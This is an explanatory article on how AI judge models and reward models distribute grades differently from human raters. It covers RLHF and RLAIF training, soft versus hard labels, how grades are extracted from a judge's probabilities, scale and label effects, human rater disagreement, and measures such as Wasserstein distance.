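# When AI judges and people distribute their grades differently, and whether it matters for alignment training

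## AI grades in training and the distributions they form

Companies train AI chatbots partly on grades. A grader rates one response or picks the better of two, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce responses like the ones that were graded well. People once did nearly all of this grading. Language models, the same kind of system as the chatbots, now do a large share of it, and researchers usually test a model grader by checking how often it agrees with people.

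A model can pass that test and still grade very differently from people. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B, and a language model gives A a probability of 0.99. The usual check counts the model as correct because it picked the same response as the majority, but it gave B a probability of only 0.01 when 40% of people preferred B.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar result with short stories. Seven student readers compared stories by GPT-5, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, with stories by the older GPT-4o on the same premises. Over 20 pairs, GPT-5 got 60.0% of the readers' votes. An ensemble of language models, chosen because its scores tracked average human ratings on an earlier set of stories, put GPT-5 ahead in all 20 pairs. The study is small, and the 95% interval on the readers'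 share runs from 43.4% to 77.5%, so they may have had no real preference. Also, 20 wins out of 20 is a count over many pairs, while 0.99 is a probability for one pair. But in both cases, the AI preference was nearly unanimous where the human preference was modest.

### How grades train a model

The model in training is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn rewards. A *judge* is a language model that grades responses. A *reward model* usually starts as a language model too, but developers train it on existing grades until it produces a single number for any response, including responses nobody has graded.

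Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines a policy and a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps:

1. Developers teach a model to follow instructions by training it on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices.
3. The policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

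Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, because optimising hard for the score tends to produce text that reads badly despite scoring well.

In step 2, the reward model gives A and B the scores r(A) and r(B). It predicts that a grader will pick A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the grader picked A, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), which raises A's score relative to B's.

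Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this process but replaces the human grader with an AI judge. The term comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on "Constitutional AI", in which a language model chose between responses based on written principles. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a capable model costs under a cent. He says RLAIF is now a default method but has not replaced human data. His rule of thumb is that human grades are noisy with little bias, while AI grades have little noise and more bias. This suggests that the two will form different distributions.

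Some versions don't use a reward model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had a judge score each response from 1 to 10 during training and used the score as the reward. More recently, developers have had a judge check each response against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. In both cases, the judge's grades reach the policy with less processing.

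### Scores, choices and labels

A grade can be a score for one response or a choice between two, and converting one to the other can easily lose information. The ensemble in the story study scored each story separately, from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as empathy and engagement, and the researchers declared the story with the higher average the winner. GPT-5's stories led by about half a point on average and won 20 out of 20 comparisons, but a two-point lead would have produced the same result. Converting choices into scores is worse, because a preference for A over B doesn't show whether both were excellent or both were terrible.

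A choice between A and B can be recorded as a *hard label*, which gives only the winner, or a *soft label*, which gives a probability for each, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to keep only the winner, even when graders have also recorded how strongly they preferred it. Meta made an exception for Llama 2 by including a term for preference strength in the training loss, but removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

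Judges make soft labels cheap. Lee and colleagues asked a language model which of two responses was better, "1" or "2", and instead of waiting for an answer they read off the probability that the model would write each digit. They trained the reward model on those probabilities. For a soft label p in favour of A, the loss is

−p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A)),

which reduces to the hard-label loss when p is 1.

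A soft label of 0.6 can therefore come from 60 people out of 100 or from one judge's probabilities on one occasion. The label doesn't show which, and the formula treats both the same way.

### Three distributions

"Distribution" can mean at least three things when people talk about grades, and it is worth keeping them apart.

The *distribution over responses* is how often a grader uses each grade across many responses. Say some people and a judge each grade the same 100 responses from 1 to 5. The people give ten 1s, twenty 2s, forty 3s, twenty 4s and ten 5s. The judge gives ten 2s, eighty 3s and ten 4s, so its grades cluster more tightly around the middle of the scale.

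The *distribution over raters* is how different people grade the same response. The 60/40 split is one example. In another, ten readers score a poem, and five give it a 2 while five give it a 4. The average is 3, even though no reader gave it a 3.

The *judge's own distribution* is the set of probabilities that one judge assigns to the possible grades for one response. In Lee and colleagues' direct method, a judge might assign 0.7 to a score of 8, 0.2 to 7 and 0.1 to 9. The method rescales the weighted average, 7.9, and uses the result as the policy's reward, so the reward doesn't reflect how sure the judge was.

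A single judge's uncertainty differs from disagreement among a population of raters, although both can take the form of distributions over labels. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the human distribution as the share of annotators who chose each label, and the judge's as the probability it gives to each label. Both are lists of numbers that add up to 1, so one can measure the gap between them, and Chen and colleagues train judges to close it.

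The 0.99 is badly wrong as an estimate of the share of people who prefer A, but nearly right as the probability that most people prefer A. Someone with no prior opinion who saw 60 of 100 votes go to A should be about 98% sure that A has a majority in the wider population the voters came from. The plainer of Lee and colleagues' prompts asked roughly "Which response is better?", and it isn't obvious that a vote share is the right answer to that question.

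A judge can also be unsure where people would agree. A judge that cannot tell which of two long proofs contains an error might give 0.6, although every mathematician who worked through them would pick the same one. A middling probability can also come from position bias rather than the merits of the responses. Because judges tend to favour a position, Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and averaged the results. The smallest model they tested, Google's PaLM 2 XS, picked the same position both times in 56% of pairs, which means it preferred a different response each time. If those two opposite verdicts are equally confident, they average to 0.5, the same label an evenly split public would produce.

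It makes sense to compare a judge's grade distribution with a human one when both cover the same responses on the same scale. The comparison can still mislead if each human grade is an average of several raters' grades, because the averages will bunch together more than any one rater's grades do.

A distribution of grades across several people can be compared like for like with one across a panel of AI judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a case in which 21 language models and seven people compared the same two responses. The models favoured A by 15 to 6, and the people favoured B by 4 to 3. All seven people found A warmer and B more direct, and every model that took a side on either quality agreed, so the two groups apparently weighted these qualities differently. One case with seven people proves little, and A was cut off in the source data.

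Grades from 21 models are not equivalent to grades from 21 independent people, though. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, warns that adding judges does not necessarily add independent measurements. With ties allowed as a third answer, the majority vote of its eight judges matched the human label only about half the time and did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

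The closest human counterpart to a judge's own distribution would be one person grading the same response repeatedly. Comparing the judge's distribution with a distribution over raters makes sense if the judge's probability is supposed to stand for a share of people. Developers can ask for that share in the prompt. They can also treat the probability as a share during training, regardless of the prompt, by using the judge's 0.99 where they would otherwise have used a vote share. The 60/40 example matters because of this second case, even though its two numbers measure different things.

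A distribution over responses and a distribution over raters don't compare at all. Raters can use the whole scale and agree on every response.

### Why the usual checks miss shape

Average scores are the easiest check for a judge to pass without distributing its grades as people do. In the example of 100 responses, the people and the judge both average exactly 3, and the judge's average would still be 3 if it gave every response a 3.

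Agreement with the majority has a similar limitation, because it ignores how confident the judge is. Lee and colleagues converted each soft label to a hard one, so that 0.6 became 1, and counted how often it matched the human choice. This treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same grade. Their best judge matched the human choice on 78.0% of summary comparisons, which is respectable given that human annotators on that dataset agree with each other 73–77% of the time. But for summaries they had kept only the comparisons where the human annotator reported high confidence. That is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it probably also removed many of the close calls where a judge's overconfidence would have been easiest to spot.

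In the clearest demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to label the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Five annotators had labelled each pair. One version learned from the most common label alone, the other mainly from the full spread of annotators' labels. Both matched the majority on 89.2% of test items, but the first version's divergence from the human distribution was 0.66 and the second's was 0.26, where zero means the distributions are identical. Labelling sentence pairs is quite different from grading chatbots, but in both tasks an accuracy score can miss such differences because it depends only on which label ranks highest.

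*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies the same check where the training itself uses rubric grades, comparing AI judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the experts' overall preference at similar rates, 75.3% and 73.9%. But Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance given how often each grader uses each verdict, was 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking and only 0.27 for Gemini. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Gemini's verdicts were more lopsided. The judges were also stricter than the experts on individual rubric items, a difference that agreement on overall preference doesn't measure.

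The ensemble in the story study had a rank correlation of 0.644 with average human ratings, but rank correlation compares only the order of the grades. It would stay the same if all of a judge's scores were squeezed into half the scale. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy or correlation with human preferences can hide the peculiarities of individual judges. Of the four models it compared, three shared a bias on response length that the fourth lacked.

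A difference in shape may not be bad, and two questions about it can't be settled by measuring agreement rates. The first is whether a judge that gives 0.99 when people split 60 to 40 is misreading the responses or applying a standard worth considering. The second is how much the difference affects the policy. A reward model fitted to 0.99 learns a much wider gap between A and B than one fitted to 0.6, but how far that gap changes what the policy writes depends on the algorithm that uses the reward model.

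## Why a judge model's grades take the shape they do

Whoever sets up the grading process makes choices that affect how a judge model's grades are distributed. Some of these choices bunch grades together or create ties even when the judge has detected a clear difference between two responses, so an odd-looking distribution isn't by itself evidence about the judge's standards.

### How a judge produces one grade

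Grading starts with a prompt that contains the user's request, the response to grade, a scale such as 1 to 9, and usually a rubric, which may describe what each grade means. The prompt may also include an instruction for the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives the grade.

The judge writes its output one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. Before each token, it computes a score for every token it could write next. When the grade is due, the scores that matter are those of the tokens "1", "2" and so on up to "9". If z(k) is the score for grade k, the probability of that grade, among all the grades on the scale, is

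p(k) = e^(z(k)/T) / Σⱼ e^(z(j)/T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that the developer chooses. At T = 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned to produce. Lowering T shifts probability towards the most probable grade, whose probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

Developers then need a rule that turns the probabilities into one grade. They can take the most likely grade, also called the mode. They can draw a grade at random according to the probabilities. Or they can take the probability-weighted mean, as Lee and colleagues did. Suppose a judge grades two responses:

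| Response | Judge's probabilities | Most likely grade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7: 0.55, 8: 0.40, 9: 0.05 | 7 | 7.5 |
| B | 7: 0.55, 6: 0.30, 5: 0.15 | 7 | 6.4 |

A and B tie under the first rule, even though the rest of A's probability lies above 7, the rest of B's lies below it, and their means differ by more than a point. Drawing a grade at random for each response puts A ahead about 70% of the time and produces a tie the other 30%.

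The rule also changes how spread out the grades are. Over these two responses, the standard deviation of the grades is 0 with the most likely grade, 0.55 with the mean and about 0.86 with random draws. In general, the variance of randomly drawn grades equals the variance of the means plus the average variance of the judge's distributions, so random draws are at least as spread out as means. A developer checking whether a judge uses less of the scale than people do could therefore reach different conclusions from the same probabilities, depending on the rule.

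Using the mean gets rid of most ties, but it also distorts grades by pulling them in from both ends of the scale. If a judge gives the top grade of 9 a probability of 0.8 and gives 8 the other 0.2, the mean is 8.8. A response can reach 9 only if the judge is certain.

*ALMA* (2024), a method for training models with few human labels, uses the mean and gets grades such as 9.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. Drawing several grades and averaging them also works but takes more computation.

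### Ties and round numbers

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much the rule matters. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the specialist grader Prometheus 2 7B. The models judged 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for reward models, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. The researchers kept only the MT-Bench pairs on which all the human judges had agreed. In some runs, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9. In others, it scored both together or just named the better one. A judge earned one point for picking the correct winner and half a point for a tie.

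Taking the mean of a judge's probability distribution over grades was more accurate than taking the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored RewardBench responses separately and without written reasoning, switching to the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Ties explain nearly all of this gap. Taking the most likely grade produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean grades picked the right winner 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the probabilities contained a preference that taking only the most likely grade discards. When the most likely grades differed, they were about as accurate as the means.

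A finer scale worked poorly as a way to reduce ties when the score was the judge's most likely grade. On a scale from 1 to 99, Llama's tie rate fell to 24%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 20%. When GPT-4o's mean grade was rounded to the nearest whole number instead, ties fell from 16% on the 9-point scale to 3% on the 99-point scale.

A judge model's grades probably take their shape partly from its tendency to give round numbers. In runs with written reasoning on MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for each number next to a multiple of 5. The 19 multiples of 5 on the scale together held about two thirds of the probability. A histogram of such grades would have spikes at numbers like 75 and 80 that don't reflect differences between the responses.

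Choices between two responses can lose information in a similar way. Because of position bias, developers often run each comparison in both orders. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. If the developer picks a winner each time, A and B tie with one win each, but if the developer averages the probabilities first, A wins with 0.65. With a prompt that also allowed ties, averaging first raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. GPT-4o had much less position bias and gained almost nothing.

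### Written reasoning makes a judge look surer

A judge that explains itself before grading usually produces a narrower distribution. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately, the standard deviation of its own distribution averaged about 0.8 points on the 9-point scale without written reasoning and 0.3 with it. For Llama, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues found a narrower distribution with reasoning in every setting where they compared the two.

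This doesn't mean that the reasoning resolved the judge's doubts. The probabilities at the end depend on the explanation the judge happened to write, and a different explanation might have led somewhere else. Imagine a judge that would spot an error in a proof in half of its possible explanations and miss it in the other half. If it spots the error it gives a 3 with near certainty, and if it misses the error it gives an 8 with near certainty. Any single run looks confident, but the judge as a whole is evenly split. In symbols, the full distribution is

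p(k) = Σₜ P(t) p(k | t),

where t runs over the possible explanations, and a single run shows only one of the p(k | t).

Wang and colleagues read the probabilities after a single explanation, which the model wrote by taking the most likely token at each step. They didn't average over many explanations, so their figures probably understate how unsure the judges were. Constitutional AI had already found that labels were overconfident after written reasoning, and clamped them towards the middle.

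Losing that spread often made the judges less accurate. When they gave scores and the researchers used the mean, the judges were more accurate without the reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But small models that had to name a winner outright often needed the reasoning. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The study used short explanations, one prompt design per setting and models from 2024 or earlier, so its results may not hold for newer models that reason at length.

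### The scale and its labels

If the scale didn't affect a judge's opinion, an item graded 4 out of 5 would get 8 out of 10. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by having six models grade 5,497 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. They rescaled every grade to between 0 and 1 and computed an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when a judge's rescaled grades for each item are identical on every scale.

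On ToxiGen, where judges rate how toxic a statement is, the average was 0.949. On MT-Bench's open-ended answers, it was 0.740, with Llama 3.3 70B at 0.868 and Mistral 7B at 0.479. Some of the inconsistency is probably noise, because the judges sampled their grades at a temperature of 1. The main comparison has no repeat runs on the same scale, so the amount of noise is unknown.

The scale also affected agreement with people. Twelve graduate students graded 150 of the items on all three scales, and the correlation between the students' average grades and the models' average grades was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. On MT-Bench, however, 0–10 did best. These correlations measure agreement, not spread, so they don't show that any particular scale compresses grades.

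Part of the scale's effect may come from the rule used to extract a grade from the judge's output. When Wang and colleagues moved Llama from 9 grades to 99 on MT-Bench without written reasoning, the preferred response changed far more under the most likely grade (0.247) than under the mean (0.048), on a measure that runs from 0 for no changes to 1.

The words attached to the numbers can matter even more. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate how the chief executives of S&P 500 companies performed in 2024, from 1 for "unsatisfactory" to 5 for "outstanding". About 60% got a 3, "meets expectations", and almost none got a 1. This tilt towards high grades, known as *leniency*, doesn't by itself set an AI judge apart from people, because it is also common among human managers, who rarely give their employees the bottom two grades.

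Rilke and Sliwka then put a target distribution in the prompt. A 1 now meant that the executive was among the worst 20% in the S&P 500, a 2 meant the next 20%, and so on. By definition, a fifth of the executives belonged in each group, but the judge gave a 1 to only 0.2% of them and a 2 to 3.4%, and the average rating rose. The grades spread out more when the judge rated five executives in one prompt, but still only 0.8% got a 1.

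The same instructions worked much better on job applications. One copy of GPT-5-mini wrote applications at five levels of quality, and another graded them without knowing the levels. With the ordinary labels and one application per prompt, most of the worst applications got a 2 or a 3. With the target distribution and five applications per prompt, about 20% of the grades fell in each category.

That near-perfect shape is weaker evidence of accurate grading than it looks, because a judge can produce it by ranking the five applications and handing out one of each grade. Five randomly chosen applications include one from each level only about 4% of the time (5!/5⁵), so this strategy would usually misgrade some of them.

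Grading in groups of five reduced the average distance between the grade and the true level from about 0.72 to 0.53. The target distribution made no significant difference to that distance, so a prompt can give the grades a better shape without making them more accurate.

In a third experiment, GPT-5-mini rated online workers who had typed out text from hard-to-read images. It received each worker's result on one page out of ten, along with the average and standard deviation for all workers. With the ordinary labels, it put 56.5% of the workers in the middle category. With the target distribution, the ratings no longer clustered there, even though the judge still rated one worker at a time from the same information. The judge could evidently distinguish between the workers, but the ordinary labels didn't specify how good a worker must be to exceed expectations.

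### When bunching is correct

The same experiment shows that a narrow range of grades can be correct. The researchers asked the judge for a rating from 0 to 100 that matched the worker's true score over all ten pages. For every extra point on the one visible page, the judge's rating rose by 0.525 points, so two workers 40 points apart on that page got ratings 21 points apart.

This is compression, but a single page is a noisy sample, and a worker who did brilliantly on it was probably a bit lucky. Somebody who wants to keep errors small should guess closer to the average. The judge's ratings almost matched the best linear prediction from the visible page, and their average error was about 9 points smaller than that of human supervisors with the same information. (This is for supervisors whose ratings didn't affect the worker's pay. Those whose ratings set a bonus were more generous and further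 off.)

Uncertainty may also help explain the missing 1s among the chief executives. The prompt gave only each executive's name and company, so the judge had to rely on what it had learned in training. But uncertainty can't fully explain the pattern, because it would pull grades towards the middle from both ends, and the judge used the top grades much more than the bottom ones.

Grades can also bunch together because of the responses themselves. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the best and worst of the models that reason before answering were only about 1.5 points apart, compared with about 3.5 points in the study's lower tier. If strong models write similarly good responses, their grades should be close together.

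### Does post-training compress grades?

Another possible cause is *post-training*, in which developers train a model that has learned to predict text (a *base model*) to follow instructions and write responses people like. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models avoided both ends of a 0–5 scale when they graded clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. They propose that human annotators tend to avoid extreme ratings and that models learn the same aversion through RLHF, which trains them on human preferences.

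The researchers ran experiments to rule out the prompt as the cause. In one, they showed GPT-5 thirty graded drawings, five for each grade. The share of top-grade drawings that it graded 5 rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of bottom-grade drawings that it graded 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. In another, they removed the medical vocabulary in case it was making the model cautious, and the share of top-grade drawings graded 5 fell to 5%. The prompt clearly affects the grades a lot, but neither change removed the compression.

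Even if the prompt isn't the whole cause, that doesn't show that RLHF is responsible. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would be to give the same drawings and rubric to a model before and after post-training. This should be possible with open models, since base models can act as judges with suitable prompts.

The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. In standard RLHF, people choose between two responses, so they have no extreme grades to avoid. The model would have to learn an aversion to extreme grades indirectly, perhaps because people prefer responses that sound moderate.

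The errors at the top of the scale don't fit reluctance very well either. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved one and to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model can use the top grade but avoids it. However, a model that was merely reluctant to give 5s should still give more of them to the better drawings. The similar counts suggest that GPT-5 couldn't tell the two groups apart by the human raters' criteria, which would also explain why the examples helped so much. The errors at the bottom fit reluctance better. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved one and to only 2 that deserved a 1, so it could tell them apart but used a very strict threshold for a 0.

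Rilke and Sliwka think instead that models learn leniency from human writing, in which performance reviews and public comments about leaders are mostly positive. The leniency would then arise before post-training. They didn't test a base model either, and both explanations predict the same grades from a finished model.

Two other studies provide indirect evidence. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to favour the maths answers it was more certain about. This helped the base model but slightly hurt the instruction-trained version, perhaps because instruction training had made it too certain. However, the study tested maths answers rather than grading, and certainty about each grade isn't the same as compression of grades across responses.

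The second is the work by Chen and colleagues, who found that on MT-Bench the divergence from the human distribution was 3.36 for an off-the-shelf model and around 0.7 for the two models they trained. Further training can therefore change a judge's distribution a great deal, but this doesn't show that ordinary post-training pushes grades towards the middle. For now, that idea is a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it.

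### Which features belong to the procedure

Ties and spikes at round numbers come most clearly from the grading procedure, and they are almost no evidence of what a judge values. A judge's near-certainty about a grade after writing one explanation is also weak evidence, because another explanation might have led to a different grade. The average and spread of the grades are only slightly better evidence when the labels are as vague as "meets expectations", because the judge has to invent the cut-offs.

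A feature of the grades is more informative if it persists when the procedure changes. The shortage of 1s for chief executives persisted under new labels and group grading, so it probably reflects something about the judge, even if only a lack of knowledge about bad executives. A judge's ranking of responses is usually more informative than its numerical grades, although position bias and a change of scale can alter the ranking too.

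People and judge models often grade by different procedures. A person who works through 100 responses remembers the earlier ones and can adjust their grading, while a judge typically sees each response in a fresh prompt. People also usually give whole numbers, whereas a judge's grade may be an average such as 7.5. Some of the difference in the shape of their grades would therefore remain even if they had identical standards.

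## Human disagreement and the measures that compare AI grades with it

Even under a perfectly controlled grading procedure, people disagree, so an AI judge has no single target to match. Two people may grade the same response differently because one is stricter in general, because they want different things from a chatbot, or because one has stopped paying attention. All three causes spread the grades out, but a judge shouldn't reproduce the variation caused by inattention.

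### What goes into one person's grade

A common way to separate the causes is to treat each grade as a sum:

grade = overall mean + response quality + rater leniency + this rater's view of this response + noise

*Response quality* is how far above or below average raters as a whole place a response. *Leniency* is how far one rater's grades are above or below other people's grades for the same responses. A rater's *view* is whatever else in their grade they would repeat if asked again. For example, someone who likes blunt advice will grade a blunt response higher than its quality and their leniency predict, and will probably do so again next month. *Noise* is the part of the grade they wouldn't repeat.

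If each person grades each response once, nobody can tell view from noise. Asking the same people to grade the same responses again separates them, because only the noise changes. Suppose the average squared difference between two grades of a response is 0.6 when the same person gives both and 1.6 when two different people do. Halving these figures gives a variance of 0.3 for noise alone and 0.8 for leniency, view and noise together. If leniency, estimated from the raters' averages, has a variance of 0.2, subtracting it and the noise from 0.8 leaves 0.3 for view.

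Choices between two responses work the same way. When 60 out of 100 people pick A, 60 may firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 may have the same faint preference for A and pick it with probability 0.6 each time they are asked. One round of votes looks the same in both cases. If researchers ask again, everyone with a firm preference repeats their choice, but only about 52% of people with a faint one do (0.6² + 0.4²).

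When people regrade an output, they may remember their earlier grade, which makes the noise in their grades look too small, or sincerely change their minds, which makes it look too large. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include the same person rating the same output twice.

Repeat grades are much easier to get from judge models than from people, because each run can start without any memory of the last. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, every judge scored every essay repeatedly, for a total of 110,571 calls. A model's scores can vary a lot between runs. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes five runs in which a model rated 232 papers at a temperature of 0.3. The intraclass correlation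 between runs was only 0.417, where 1 would mean perfect repetition. Averaging two ratings of each paper raised the correlation with the study's ground truth from 0.396, for a single rating, to 0.460. Part of a judge's disagreement with people can therefore be noise that averaging over a few more calls would remove.

### Disagreement as information

Machine learning researchers have usually treated everything except response quality as error, and a majority vote is an easy way to remove it. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) challenged the underlying assumption that every item has one correct label. They argued that disagreement can reveal an ambiguous item or a badly designed set of categories. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, made a similar argument about training data, models and evaluation. In terms of the sum above, all three researchers think the raters'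 views are worth keeping.

Raters can disagree for different reasons, though, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters judging how "helpful" a response is. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They may have the same values but be answering different questions. Regrading can't reveal this, because each person would stick to their own reading. If the raters value different things, a developer might train models for different users, but if they read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it.

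One person can also find several grades correct for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. It happens when the instructions are vague or the context is missing. A comment may be toxic if its author meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke. A rater who can't tell might accept both "toxic" and "not toxic", but most rating forms make the rater pick one.

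Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information. Suppose 60% of raters pick "toxic". This could mean that 60% think only "toxic" is correct and 40% think only "not toxic" is, or that 20% think only "toxic" is correct and the other 80% accept both answers and pick one at random. In the second case, every rater considers "toxic" a reasonable answer, compared with 60% in the first.

In Guerdan and colleagues' notation, θ lists the share of raters who hold each possible set of acceptable answers, and O lists the share who pick each answer when they must choose. The two are connected by

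O = Fθ,

where F contains the probability that a rater with a given set picks each answer. They prove that O determines θ only if the form has an option for every possible set. Adding "maybe", with an instruction to use it when both answers are reasonable, achieves this for a yes-or-no question. Otherwise, researchers can ask raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable.

The format affects comparisons between judges and people because judges break these ties differently. The researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model for both a forced choice and a set of acceptable answers. When a model accepted both answers, the one it picked under a forced choice varied a lot between models and between tasks. Two graders with identical opinions can therefore appear to disagree. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral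 Small ranked second to last. When the comparison used acceptable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude did 30% worse at matching human decisions about which content to suppress.

That result depends partly on assumptions about the human raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of values for how often a person who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiments show that the ranking of judges could change this much, but finding out how often it does would require asking people to mark every answer they find acceptable. This needn't take much work, since about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate F fairly well in the simulations.

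### Preferences people form when asked

A rater may also have no opinion until the question is asked. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology to argue that this happens often in RLHF. In a classic study by the political scientist Philip Converse, many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. *Constructed preferences* are a milder case, in which people form a judgement from whatever considerations stand out at the time. Which considerations stand out can depend on the wording. For example, people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

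The researchers looked for both in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. They found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Of these 136 cases, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and response. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task errors and one as a real preference that was still forming. The 57% is a share of cases selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of the content. For example, an unstable rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, while an unstable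 rating of a reply about Kanye West as a role model counted as a constructed preference.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, though this analysis used only three such pairs. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a close paraphrase.

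In PluriHarms, such inconsistency didn't average out across raters. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers don't know whether training on the filtered ratings would produce a better reward model.

They also don't want to discard every unstable answer. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. They think preferences between clearly better and clearly worse responses are probably stable. They are concerned about raters who have no preference, or whose answers depend on features that a model shouldn't learn, such as wording and presentation order.

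### What a judge could reproduce

A reasonable goal for a judge that gives one grade per response is to match the response's quality. Matching people's average leniency is also useful when grades have to clear a fixed threshold, such as "publish anything above 4", but it makes no difference when a developer only compares responses graded by the same judge, because adding the same amount to every grade leaves the differences between them unchanged.

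A single grade can't show how raters disagree, but a judge that produces probabilities could predict how their views divide. For that to work, the developer has to decide whose views count and the human data has to include enough raters to show the division.

Copying human noise would only make a judge that gives single grades less reliable. But a judge that predicts vote shares has to allow for that noise, because it pulls the votes towards an even split. If everyone has the same faint preference for A and would pick it 60% of the time, the right prediction is 60%. The vote share doesn't separate firm objections to A from hesitation, so a developer who wants to know how many people would firmly object needs data in which the same people grade the same answers more than once.

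### Measuring the shape of grades

The simplest comparison between a judge's grades and people's is the *spread ratio*,

spread ratio = s_J / s_H,

where s_J and s_H are the standard deviations of the judge's and the human grades. A value below 1 indicates compression.

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far grades would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale it is

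W = Σₖ |F_J(k) − F_H(k)|, for k = 1 to 4,

where F(k) is the share of grades at or below k. If everybody's 3 became a 4, the distance would be 1.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares the shares of each grade instead. If P and Q are the human and judge distributions and M is the average of the two, it is

JSD = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k)).

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no grades in common.

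Suppose people give each grade from 1 to 5 to 20% of responses. Judge 1 gives grades near the middle, Judge 2 gives only 1s and 5s, and a third grader randomly shuffles the human grades among the responses. The human grades and those from all three graders average exactly 3.

| Grader | Share of grades 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
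| People | 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20% | – | – | – |
| Judge 1 | 0 / 20 / 60 / 20 / 0% | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Judge 2 | 50 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 50% | 1.41 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Random shuffle | 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

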